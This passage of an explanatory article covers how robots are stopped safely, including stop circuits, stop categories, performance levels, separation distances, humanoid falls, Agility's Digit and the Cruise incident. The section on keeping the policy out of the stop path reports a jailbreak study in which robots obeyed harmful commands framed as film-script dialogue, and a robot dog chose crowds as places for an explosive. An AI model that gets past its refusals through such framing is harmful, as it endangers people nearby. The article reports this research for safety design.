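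Both circuits lead to a safety controller, a small computer or set of relays that handles only safety signals. It compares the two circuits, and if one opens while the other stays closed, it stops the robot and reports a fault. A laser scanner connects in much the same way, through two outputs that switch off when something enters its protective zone. Many scanners also test each output at regular intervals by switching it off too briefly for the robot to react. According to ABB's *Overview of robot stopping functions*, all the hardware stops it describes use two channels.

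The safety controller acts on the drives, the power electronics that feed the motors. A motor turns only while its drive switches the current through the windings in the right pattern. A function called safe torque off blocks this switching, so the motor can't produce turning force. The drive can stay connected to the power supply. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a glossary for its drives, notes that this saves money and shortens the response time.

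Safe torque off doesn't slow the robot down, so a motor that is already turning will coast. For this reason, Schneider Electric describes the function's purpose as preventing an unintended start. In the robot arm covered by Doosan Robotics' manual text *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction*, safe torque off is therefore combined with safe brake control, which applies the joint brakes at the same time. In most robot arms a spring closes each brake and an electric current holds it open, so the brakes also close if the power fails.

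### Stop categories

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which differ in when the motors lose power:

| Stop category | What happens | Motor power afterwards | Drive function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off at once and the brakes stop the joints. | Off | Safe torque off (STO) |
| 1 | The motors slow the robot in a controlled way, and then the power goes off. | Off | Safe stop 1 (SS1) |
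| 2 | The motors slow the robot in a controlled way and then hold it still. | On | Safe stop 2 (SS2) |

A category 0 stop gives up control of the arm's path. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path until it stands still. If an arm is reaching through the window of a car body, a category 1 stop is less likely to swing it into the frame. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* also warns that category 0 stops wear out the joint brakes and advises customers to use them only when they can't avoid it.

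A category 1 stop needs the drives and the controller to keep working for a fraction of a second longer than a category 0 stop does. If the fault may be in that equipment, cutting the power immediately is the better choice. This explains why, according to Omron's safety manual for a robot arm, pressing the emergency stop button causes a category 1 stop, while most faults in the safety functions cause a category 0 stop, after which someone has to restart the system.

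After a category 2 stop the motors still have power, so something has to check that the robot stays still. This check is called monitored standstill. According to the technical manual on industrial robots from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, the robot stops when a person enters its area but stays under power. If it moves, that triggers an immediate stop similar to an emergency stop. Once the sensors confirm that everyone has left, the robot may resume without anyone pressing a restart button, which saves time and wear.

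Not all manufacturers accept this use. *Stop Category*, from the industrial sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for shutdowns in the event of danger and allows it only for changing operating modes. Monitoring probably accounts for most of the disagreement. A category 2 stop leaves the arm powered, so without monitoring, a person standing next to it relies on the same software that was moving it a moment earlier. Monitoring adds an independent device that can still cut the power.

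### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person presses the emergency stop because something has gone wrong, but a protective stop is often part of ordinary work. For example, a scanner stops the robot when a worker walks up to it, and the robot continues after the worker leaves. ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop* lists separate controller inputs for the two, and either input can cause a category 0 or category 1 stop. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of company rules, requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

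*Robot stopping functions*, a text from an ABB manual, calls the emergency stop a complementary measure that must not replace safeguards such as fences and scanners. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes an early death that shows why. In 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford factory in Michigan to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. Half an hour passed before anyone found his body. An emergency stop button could not have saved him, because nobody saw what was happening.

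In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence to repair a robot. Opening the fence would have triggered a protective stop that cut the robot's power, but climbing over it did not. When the arm pinned him, his colleagues didn't know how to switch the robot off.

People who program a robot often have to stand within its reach, where a fence or scanner would keep stopping the work. OSHA describes the usual solution, a handheld control with a three-position switch. The robot moves only while the programmer holds the switch in the middle position, and at no more than 25 centimetres per second. It stops if the programmer lets go of the switch or squeezes it harder, either of which a startled person might do.

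### Keeping the policy out of the path

The stop signal does not pass through any of the components that run the policy. The robot's main computer may receive a message that the robot has stopped, but the stop does not depend on a reply.

One reason to keep the stop separate from the learned policy is that engineers have to know the longest time a stop can take, including delays caused by faults, and a large neural network on a busy computer has no firm upper limit on its response time. Developers also keep retraining their policies. If the stop ran through the policy, each new version would cast doubt on earlier evidence that the stop works. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary* (2026), a position paper on robots run by foundation models (large models trained on broad data), makes a similar case for separate safety modules, which engineers can verify and update independently. It proposes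 one layer that assesses risk throughout the robot's software and another that can block a decision or alter a movement.

The most important reason is that the policy itself may have gone wrong. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford argued in *Science Robotics* in April that AI-enabled robots need several layers of safeguards because people can trick them into unsafe actions (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond alignment*). In *AI robots can go rogue*, one of the researchers, Barez (2026), describes tests in which robots refused direct commands such as hitting a person, but complied when the team presented a request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds of people as the best places to put an explosive device. The team used only text prompts and didn't tamper with the hardware.

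Barez concludes that developers should create safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. The *Science Robotics* researchers as a group recommend a broader mix, according to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). They want explicit written rules for the AI model, checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that includes information about safety. The rules and the training act on the model itself, so they depend on it to some extent.

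Barez's argument is convincing for the brake. A relay doesn't process language, so no instruction or argument can keep it from opening. The zones are harder to build, because the robot has to locate people before it can keep its arms away from them. If a neural network does that from camera images, the zones still depend on an AI being right, although a different one with a narrower task. A robot that helps an elderly person out of bed also has to touch them, so it couldn't do its job if its arms could never enter the zone around that person.

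In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) encountered the boundary between the two kinds of system in practice. They used neural networks to find people in camera images and slowed a robot arm when somebody came close. While running, the arm accepted changes to its speed limit only through safety-rated inputs, so they had to send each command through a safety controller. This made the commands more likely to reach the arm correctly but did not make the detection more reliable. If the network missed a person, the safety controller would still pass on the wrong speed. They present their system as a feasibility study, not as certified safety equipment.

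### Performance levels

The standard ISO 13849-1 rates safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to do its job, for example when a relay's contacts weld together and can't open. The ratings are called performance levels and run from a to e. Certifico, a website on technical safety, gives the limits:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one dangerous failure in |
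|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 hours |
| b | $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 hours |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$ | about 330,000 hours |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 1 million hours |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 10 million hours |

Level d, which is common for industrial robots, means an average of one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. A robot running day and night would have one every 114 to 1,140 years on average, and a fleet of 10,000 such robots would have between about 9 and 88 a year. Most of these failures would probably hurt nobody, because someone could be injured only if they needed the stop before a check found the fault.

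Ordinary components can reach these levels if engineers duplicate them and test them often. Suppose each of two channels fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, a rate that would put a single channel at level a. If the failures are independent and an engineer checks the channels once a year, both will be out of action together about once in 1.2 million hours, which is just inside level d. If the controller checks them every hour, this will happen about once in ten billion hours.

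That second figure is too optimistic, because some causes, such as water in a shared connector, disable both channels at once. If one channel failure in fifty is of this kind, the pair fails once in five million hours, however often the controller checks it. The result is still level d, but shared causes now account for nearly all of the risk. This is another reason not to send both channels through the computer that runs the policy, since a crash there would disable both.

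Stop categories are easy to confuse with the categories in ISO 13849-1, which describe how a safety function's components are arranged. In a category 3 structure, a single fault must not disable the safety function. A table in the same Omron manual, on ManualsHive, lists the joint speed limit as category 2 and an external emergency stop button as category 3, both at level d. Category 2 here refers to the structure, so it doesn't mean that the motors keep their power.

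The older edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, generally required level d with a category 3 structure. The February 2025 edition is more flexible. Part 1, which covers the robot itself, divides robots into two classes (ISO, 2025). According to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions, Class I is for very weak robots and usually requires only level b, while the great majority of robots belong to Class II and must meet higher requirements. For Part 2, which covers the complete installation, SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* reports that each safety function now gets its own level, based on the risk.

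Neural networks that detect people are far less reliable than level d requires. In *Humanoid robots*, lectures at the Czech Technical University, Hoffmann (2024) warns that solutions that work 99.9% of the time aren't good enough here. Suppose a detector misses one approaching person in a thousand and people approach the robot ten times an hour. It will miss somebody about every 100 hours, which is at least 10,000 times as often as level d allows. Adding a second detector might not solve the problem, because both could miss the same crouching worker.

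### The protective separation distance

A protective stop works only if it starts early enough. Speed and separation monitoring is a method that slows or stops the robot before a person can reach it. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum distance, and in Part 2 of the new standard, ISO (2025) has incorporated most of that specification and made an annex on the separation distance mandatory. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula:

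$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The terms are as follows:

- $S_p$ is the protective separation distance. The robot has to begin stopping when a person is this far away.
- $S_h$ is how far the person moves before the robot stands still. At a constant speed $v_h$ it equals $v_h(T_r+T_s)$, where $T_r$ is the reaction time and $T_s$ the stopping time.
- $S_r$ is how far the robot moves during the reaction time. At a constant speed $v_r$ it equals $v_rT_r$.
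- $S_s$ is how far the robot moves while it is stopping.
- $C$ is the intrusion distance, which is how far part of a body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ is the uncertainty in the measured position of the person.
- $Z_r$ is the uncertainty in the position of the robot.

The reaction time includes detecting the person, processing the signal and activating the stop. The stopping time runs from then until the robot stands still. Hoffmann points out that the stopping time varies with the robot's posture, speed, tool and load.

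If the sensors can't measure how fast the person is moving, the calculation assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Suppose the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. Allow 0.2 metres for $C$, $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ together. Then

$$S_p = 1.6\,(0.1+0.3) + 1\,(0.1) + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09\ \text{m}$$

The person's own movement accounts for 0.64 metres, more than everything else combined. If the stop had to wait 0.5 seconds for the policy, the reaction time would be 0.6 seconds and the result would be

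$$S_p = 1.6\,(0.6+0.3) + 1\,(0.6) + 0.15 + 0.2 = 2.39\ \text{m}$$

Each extra second of delay adds 2.6 metres to the distance needed between a person and the robot, because both are moving. If that distance applies in every direction, the area people have to stay out of becomes nearly five times as large.

The allowances depend mostly on the sensor. For light-beam sensors, Bricher and Müller quote the formula $C = 8(d-14)$ in millimetres. Here $d$ is the sensor's detection capability, roughly the smallest object it reliably detects. If $d$ is 30 millimetres, $C$ is 128 millimetres, which leaves about 7 centimetres of the 0.2 metres for the two position errors.

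Camera systems based on neural networks need much larger allowances. In Bricher and Müller's tests, the delay between perceiving a person and slowing the robot was almost 0.9 seconds, long enough for a person to walk about 1.4 metres. Within four metres of the camera, their best method located body parts to within 15 centimetres in depth, but beyond five metres the errors could exceed half a metre. One of the methods failed to detect people in certain poses. The system still shortened the robot's working cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment, because it distinguished people from objects and heads from hands.

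Himmelsbach and colleagues want to save time in a similar way. Ordinary scanners treat a driverless cart like a person, so the robot slows down for both. The researchers propose letting carts come closer before the robot reacts, and they use thermal cameras, which detected people at up to four metres, to tell the two apart. The shorter distance makes mistakes more serious. Clothing hides much of the body's heat, and if the system mistook a well-covered worker for a cart, it would begin stopping the robot too late.

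The formula also allows a robot to slow down instead of stopping. If the robot in the example moves at 0.25 metres per second and brakes just as hard, the required distance falls from 1.09 to about 0.51 metres. Many installations therefore slow the robot when a person enters an outer zone and stop it when the person enters an inner one.

Like the safety filters, the calculation depends on the assumed braking. If the robot brakes 25% less strongly than expected, it needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop, and the correct distance is 1.30 metres, 21 centimetres more than the controller allows. Engineers can measure braking on the installed robot, unlike a filter's predictions in a changing scene. Part 1 of the new standard includes a mandatory method for measuring stopping time and distance, along with safety functions that limit them. OSHA recommends that employers repeat these checks while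 the robot is in service, since brakes wear and loads change.

### Power and force limiting

A robot can't stay a metre away from someone if it has to hand them a tool. For such tasks, the standard allows power and force limiting, which permits contact only if it is too gentle to injure anyone. OSHA describes two ways to achieve this. The robot may be so light, slow or weak that it can't do much harm, or it may have safety functions that monitor its speed and force and stop it when it touches something.

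The permitted force and pressure depend on the part of the body and on the type of contact. In transient contact, the robot bumps a hand that is free to move away. In quasi-static contact, it traps the hand against a table or another fixed object. A simple model shows why trapping is worse. If the body part behaves like a spring, the peak force in a collision is

$$F_{\max} = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}\right)^{-1}$$

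Here $v$ is the speed at impact, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, $m_r$ is the moving mass of the robot and $m_h$ is the mass of the body part. If an arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms hits a free hand of 0.6 kilograms, $\mu$ is 0.57 kilograms, because the hand moves away. If the table holds the hand in place, $\mu$ is 10 kilograms and the peak force is about four times as high. Halving the speed halves the force in both cases, which is why these robots usually work slowly.

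Engineers also measure collisions rather than relying on the model alone. Bricher and Müller set their arm to stop when the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 newton-metres, then measured the force and pressure of ten collisions at each of five speeds. They used the results to set a maximum arm speed for each part of the body it might hit. OSHA says designers should prevent contact with the face, temples and throat.

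Many systems combine the two methods, so that the robot works fast when nobody is near and slows to a safe contact speed when somebody approaches. Even at that speed, a robot holding a dangerous object can hurt someone. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because the safety of contact depends on the whole application, including the tool and the object. This is a problem for a robot run by a VLA, which may be asked to fetch scissors after engineers have measured its contact forces with cardboard boxes. Under the same force limit, the pressure at the tip of a blade is far higher than at the side of a box.

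### What a stop does not prevent

A stop can't undo harm done before it triggers, and it may trigger too late to protect someone who is running, because the separation formula assumes a walking person. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds the robot in the example needs to stop, and would reach the robot while it was still moving. A stop also has no effect on an object that has already left the gripper. OSHA's list of the main hazards of industrial robots includes parts that fly off when a gripper or power tool breaks.

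Cutting power to the motors leaves other energy in the machine. Springs stay compressed, capacitors stay charged and air cylinders stay under pressure. If a hydraulic line bursts, the loss of pressure can drop the arm on a worker. Even after an emergency stop, OSHA therefore requires workers to isolate these energy sources and lock them off before maintenance, a procedure known as lockout/tagout.

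Gravity also keeps pulling on the arm and its load. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, notes that safe torque off needs additional measures, such as mechanical brakes, on vertical axes. Brakes on the arm don't keep an unpowered gripper closed, however. Some machines become dangerous when they stop because they fall over or block a road.

A stop can also end too soon. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker was cleaning the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume its program, and the robot struck the worker. The stop had worked, but the restart depended on a sensor that gave the same signal for a clean reflector as for an empty area.

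Finally, a scanner can't distinguish some harmful actions from normal ones, as with the boxes left across a fire exit. Barez gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the robot makes the same movement whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Force limits don't help, because the robot never touches the child. A distance limit might, but it would also prevent the robot from serving tea to anyone sitting at the table. In the robot dog experiment, a scanner could have kept the dog from bumping into people, but leaving a package beside them would not have triggered it.

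Robey and colleagues call for context-aware safeguards to catch such cases. Such a check has to recognise the mug, the hand and the package, so it would almost certainly be a learned model and have the same difficulty reaching level d as the person detectors. Developers can still add it alongside the hardware stop. As long as the check can only stop the robot and never cancel a stop, adding it does not make a kettle accident more likely to be missed.

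## Robots that are not safe when they stop

Adding a check that can only stop a robot is harmless if stopping is safe, as it usually is for a cart on a level floor. But a two-legged robot can fall over and a drone drops out of the air when their motors lose power, and a driverless car can come to rest in fast traffic. Engineers have to plan how these machines stop as carefully as they plan any other movement.

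### Why a two-legged robot falls

A robot's support polygon is the area enclosed by a string stretched tight around all the points where the robot touches the floor. A motionless robot stays up without power if its joints hold and its centre of mass is above this area. A cart meets this condition easily because its wheels are far apart and its weight sits low between them. A humanoid standing on two feet may have a margin of only a few centimetres. While walking, it often stands on one foot with its centre of mass moving towards the edge of the polygon or already past it.

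If a humanoid robot loses power and its joints have no brakes, its knees and hips fold and it collapses. If the joints have brakes, the robot freezes in whatever pose it was in. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) report the findings of a study group at the engineering association IEEE. They point out that "braked and powered off" is the conventional safe state for a factory arm but isn't necessarily safe for a humanoid, and that engineers should assume a locked pose is unstable.

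Even a well-balanced statue topples if it was moving fast enough when it froze. Treat the robot as a single mass at height $h$, with a horizontal distance $d$ between that mass and the front edge of the feet. The robot tips over the edge if its forward speed exceeds roughly

$$v_{\max} = d\sqrt{g/h}$$

where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². For a mass one metre up and 10 centimetres behind the toes, the limit is 0.31 metres per second, which is a slow shuffle. In this simple model the same limit applies to a robot that still has power but doesn't take another step, because its feet can push only on the floor beneath them. At 1 metre per second the toes would have to be 32 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass. A robot walking at that speed therefore has to keep walking for a moment in order to stop.

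Roboticists knew about this problem long before humanoids reached warehouses. By 2006, researchers in Japan had published methods for planning a walking humanoid's emergency stop so that it came to rest on its feet.

The load a robot carries also matters. Agility Robotics' latest humanoid, Digit 5, is nearly six feet tall (about 1.8 metres), weighs 284 pounds (129 kilograms) and can lift 50 pounds (23 kilograms), according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). If a robot of that weight holds that load 40 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 6 centimetres. A 10-centimetre margin shrinks to 4, and the speed limit falls to about 0.12 metres per second. The robot can lean back to compensate, but if its gripper then opens when the power fails, it may fall backwards.

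How much harm a fall does depends on who is near. A stiff pole 1.8 metres long that starts from a lean of five degrees takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor, and its top lands at about 7 metres per second. In the formula for the protective separation distance, the fall becomes part of the stop. With the same walking speed, reaction time and allowances as in the robot-arm example, the result is

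$$S_p = 1.6\,(0.1+1.3) + 1\,(0.1) + 1.8 + 0.2 = 4.34\ \text{m}$$

which is four times the 1.09 metres that the arm needed. A real humanoid doesn't fall like a pole, since its knees may fold and its arms may stick out, so this is only a rough figure. Behind a fence, the same fall would damage the robot and whatever it was carrying. In an open aisle it could kill someone.

Prather and Keller's report includes an example of how a standard could grade robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

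| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot cuts power to everything at once. |
| 1 | Brakes absorb the energy of the movement. |
| 2 | The robot curls up to endanger a smaller area, whatever is around it. |
| 3 | The robot checks its surroundings, then plans and makes the safest quick movement to a safe state. At a sub-level, the joints keep enough power to do this even after the main supply fails. |
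| 4 | The robot always moves in such a way that a collapse would miss people. |

Level 4 is the most demanding in daily work, but nothing needs to function after the failure. It uses the same logic as a safety filter, with falling in a harmless direction as the backup manoeuvre. A crowded aisle may have no such direction, in which case the robot would have to stay out.

### How Agility changed Digit's stop

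Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company's safety equipment developed. Up to the third generation of its Digit robot, the only safety equipment was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication between the controller and the robot had problems, the robot fell, which created a risk nobody had accounted for.

It is good design for a factory arm to stop when a cable is cut, but a similar failure made Digit fall, and Digit is heavy enough to injure someone.

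Agility's next version of Digit added a dedicated onboard safety computer, which can step in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Losing communication now also triggers a controlled stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the computer's safety functions meet performance level d.

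On a walking robot, a category 1 stop needs working drives, a working controller, balance software, joint sensors and perhaps another step or two. The stop therefore depends partly on the complicated software that an independent stop circuit is meant to bypass. If the balance software has failed, a category 1 stop can't keep the robot upright. The level d rating also doesn't measure how often Digit stays on its feet.

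Agility concluded that these measures weren't enough to guarantee people's safety and put every Digit in the field behind physical barriers. The barriers take up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20. If those are feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

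In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without them. The robot's sensors and AI software scan for people. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the robot responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees as somebody comes round a corner. The response varies with the kind of human presence the system detects, so Digit 5 would probably reach level 3 on the IEEE group's example scale if it works as described.

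Sitting down makes mechanical sense because it lowers the robot's centre of mass and can put more of the robot in contact with the floor, so a later loss of power has much less effect. But the robot needs power and time to sit. If sitting takes two seconds, a person walking towards the robot covers 3.2 metres in that time, so sitting protects them only if the software detects them at least that far away.

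Agility has added protection from outside the robot, perhaps for this reason. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that, under a partnership with the safety company FORT Robotics, a supervisor can carry a pendant that stops the robot, and other equipment can extend detection beyond Digit's own sensors. For example, a wall sensor could detect someone hidden from the robot's cameras by a shelf.

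### What assessors have and haven't approved

Agility, the maker of Digit 5, says its goal for the robot is "cooperative safety", which it defines as working in the same space as people, at a safe distance, without barriers. This definition doesn't cover a robot that hands someone a box or helps them out of bed.

The independent assessment that Agility Robotics has publicised concerns an earlier Digit. *Beyond the Hype* announces that the robot passed a field evaluation by an OSHA-recognised testing laboratory. Such evaluations cover mechanical, electric-shock and interaction hazards on site. Agility acknowledges that they are site-specific, but it also calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset". That is too strong, because OSHA recognises the laboratory, not the robot, and the laboratory assessed Digit at one customer's site. Since all of Agility's deployed humanoids worked behind barriers,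 the result can't show that Digit is safe without barriers.

NVIDIA, which supplies the computer that runs Digit's human detection, has announced that its own inspection lab will help check the new robot's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against existing standards "before final third-party certification". This inspection is useful preparation, but a supplier is less independent than a certifier. When Agility went public in November 2026, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger* that customers would get early access in the first half of 2027 and that general sales would follow later that year. Neither that report nor the coverage of the launch mentions a certificate for Digit 5. In March, Agility had still said it was on track to deliver a cooperatively safe humanoid in 2026.

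Agility also cites more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the hours would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 22,000 hours. Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a rate about 46 times lower. The hours also come from earlier robots behind barriers, so they are very weak evidence that Digit 5 detects people reliably. Companies normally establish such ratings by analysing how components fail, because waiting for accidents would take too long, but this works less well for balance and learned perception.

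### The missing standard

Certifiers also lack a standard written for robots of this kind. The proposal for one, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, lists the gaps in existing standards. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't cover industrial sites. Prather and Keller found only one safety standard that doesn't exclude legged robots, the American R15.08-1, and it covers tipping only when the cause is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

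ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels or arms. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it doesn't cover homes, shops or hospital wards. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, which would leave out a humanoid that someone steers remotely around a factory. A separate Part 2 will cover how customers install and use the robots.

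In mid-2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20). A draft at this stage normally still has to go to a ballot of ISO's national members, so publication before 2027 is very unlikely. Digit 5 may therefore reach its first customers before the standard is published.

The standard is difficult to write because several of the usual methods don't suit these robots. Performance levels are based on dangerous failures per hour, which works for a relay that wears out. But a humanoid can fall while every component is working, for example because someone bumped into it on a wet ramp. Prather and Keller argue that success rates for particular manoeuvres under particular conditions would describe this risk better. They point to driverless cars, where engineers already analyse hazards that arise without any malfunction.

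There is no agreed way to measure those success rates. The IEEE group found no published test methods specifically for humanoids and no standard procedure for validating a safety function that depends on balance. It suggests tests in which the robot is pushed while standing on a slope, walks over uneven ground, carries loads of different weights, or falls on purpose and recovers. Committees would then have to decide what result is good enough for each kind of workplace.

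Existing standards also commonly require that a stop introduce no new hazards. A humanoid that throws out an arm or steps sideways to avoid falling may break this rule, even if falling would have been more dangerous. The study group argues that standards for balancing robots can only aim to reduce the risk of a fall, because no design eliminates it. That seems right, but it means someone has to decide how much risk from these movements is acceptable in exchange for fewer falls.

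### Cars that stop and then move

A driverless car may stop in a dangerous place. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term minimal risk condition for the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The car may then wait for remote staff. Stopping in the lane may be good enough on a quiet street, but on a motorway another vehicle could hit the stationary car, so it should try to reach the hard shoulder. Developers therefore program cars to choose between stopping at once and pulling over.

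In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but struck her too, and came to a stop. It should have stayed there, but it tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

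The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the boards of Cruise and General Motors. Its report, published in January 2024, included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car's software had classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond by pulling out of traffic. A wide-angle camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them as part of a person.

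Pulling over is a reasonable rule after a scrape on a busy road, but the car applied it after misdiagnosing the impact, and moved off from a stop without good evidence that the way was clear. An attentive human driver who had just hit something would get out and look. A car that can't do this needs to assume that an unexplained impact may have involved a person and stay where it is, at least at city speeds. On a motorway the right choice is less clear, because staying put endangers the passengers.

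Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after similar crashes. In its recall filing with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, Cruise estimated that with the old software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would rarely reveal a fault like that. Simulation could reveal it, but only if somebody had included a scenario with a pedestrian trapped under the car.

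### Drones

Drones have no equivalent of the brake. A drone with several rotors that loses power 30 metres up hits the ground about two and a half seconds later at roughly 24 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. While it has power, it can hover and wait for instructions, but only until its battery runs down. A fixed-wing drone generally can't hover, because it has to keep moving to stay in the air.

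Drones therefore need a routine for ending the flight. In a common version, a drone that loses its radio link climbs to a preset height to clear trees and buildings, flies back to where it took off, and lands. This requires working motors, a known position and enough battery for the trip. If the battery is too low, the drone can land where it is, though that might be on a road or in a lake. If the motors fail, a parachute may help, provided the drone is high enough for it to open. A well-designed drone has several fallbacks, each of which needs less working equipment than the one before.

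### What to do with a half-finished task

A robot may also have to stop when there is no danger or fault, because a person or a control system has withdrawn its permission to act. A customer might have cancelled an order, for example, or a supervisor might have lost confidence in the policy. Stopping alone isn't enough in these cases, because a robot that stops halfway through lifting a box is still holding it. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define approved exit states, meaning conditions in which the robot may leave a task unfinished.

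Factories already have some of these exits. PackML, a set of standard machine states for packaging lines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes such as mixing chemicals, distinguish between holding, stopping and aborting. Many valves have a fail position, open or closed, that a spring moves them to when they lose power. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check whether these provisions cover everything an autonomous robot does. They probably won't cover a learned policy that can pick up almost any object and carry it almost anywhere.

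For a humanoid that moves boxes from a shelf to a conveyor, an exit plan might look like this:

| When permission ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Before the robot touches the box | It steps back from the shelf and sits down. |
| With the box half off the shelf | It pushes the box back, then sits down. |
| While walking with the box, nobody near | It stops walking, sets the box on the floor and sits down. |
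| While walking with the box, a person close by | It comes to a halt on its feet, keeps hold of the box and waits for the person to leave. |
| With the box partly on the conveyor | It finishes placing the box, unless the supervisor has blocked that item. |

The last row shows why withdrawn permission differs from a safety stop. As Gill-Lakhowal notes, an action can be physically safe and still be unauthorised. If the supervisor stopped the robot because the box contains contaminated medicine, finishing the task is what they wanted to prevent. The robot therefore has to receive the reason for the withdrawal along with the signal, or its plan has to assume the worst reason.

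An exit plan that lets a robot finish "safely" can also let it keep running after it has been told to stop. If the policy decides when it has reached a good stopping point, nobody is really in control of the robot. Each exit should have a time limit that a separate controller enforces. The emergency stop should still override the whole plan, even though this may make a humanoid fall.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the plan by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's response with the approved exit. If the robot handles withdrawal badly during only 0.6 seconds of a one-minute task, each test has a 1% chance of finding the problem, and engineers need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Simulation makes that many tests practical, but developers would first have to put the stopping routines into the simulator, which Aljalbout and colleagues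 found they almost never do. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors, since at 1 metre per second a two-second delay lets a robot carry its box another two metres without permission.

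## What limits a person who has to interrupt a robot

When a person interrupts a robot, the time the stop signal takes to reach the motors is usually a small part of the delay. Before the signal is sent, the hazard has to become visible, and the person has to notice it, understand it, decide to act and reach the control, all while the robot keeps moving.

### From seeing the hazard to pressing the button

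Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the person's share of the delay into perceiving, deciding and moving:

$$T = T_p + T_d + T_m, \qquad T_m = I \log_2\left(\frac{D}{S} + 0.5\right)$$

Perception, $T_p$, typically takes 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, or longer if the movement is hard to see. The formula for the hand movement, $T_m$, is a version of Fitts' law, where $D$ is the distance from the hand to the button, $S$ is the size of the button and $I$ is a constant of about 0.1 seconds. A hand therefore needs about 0.13 seconds to reach a 2.5-centimetre button from 5 centimetres away, and 0.40 seconds from 40 centimetres away. The shorter figure fits the measurements in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989), in which 12 men holding a robot's control unit reached its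 stop button in 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average. They were fastest when the button was on the front.

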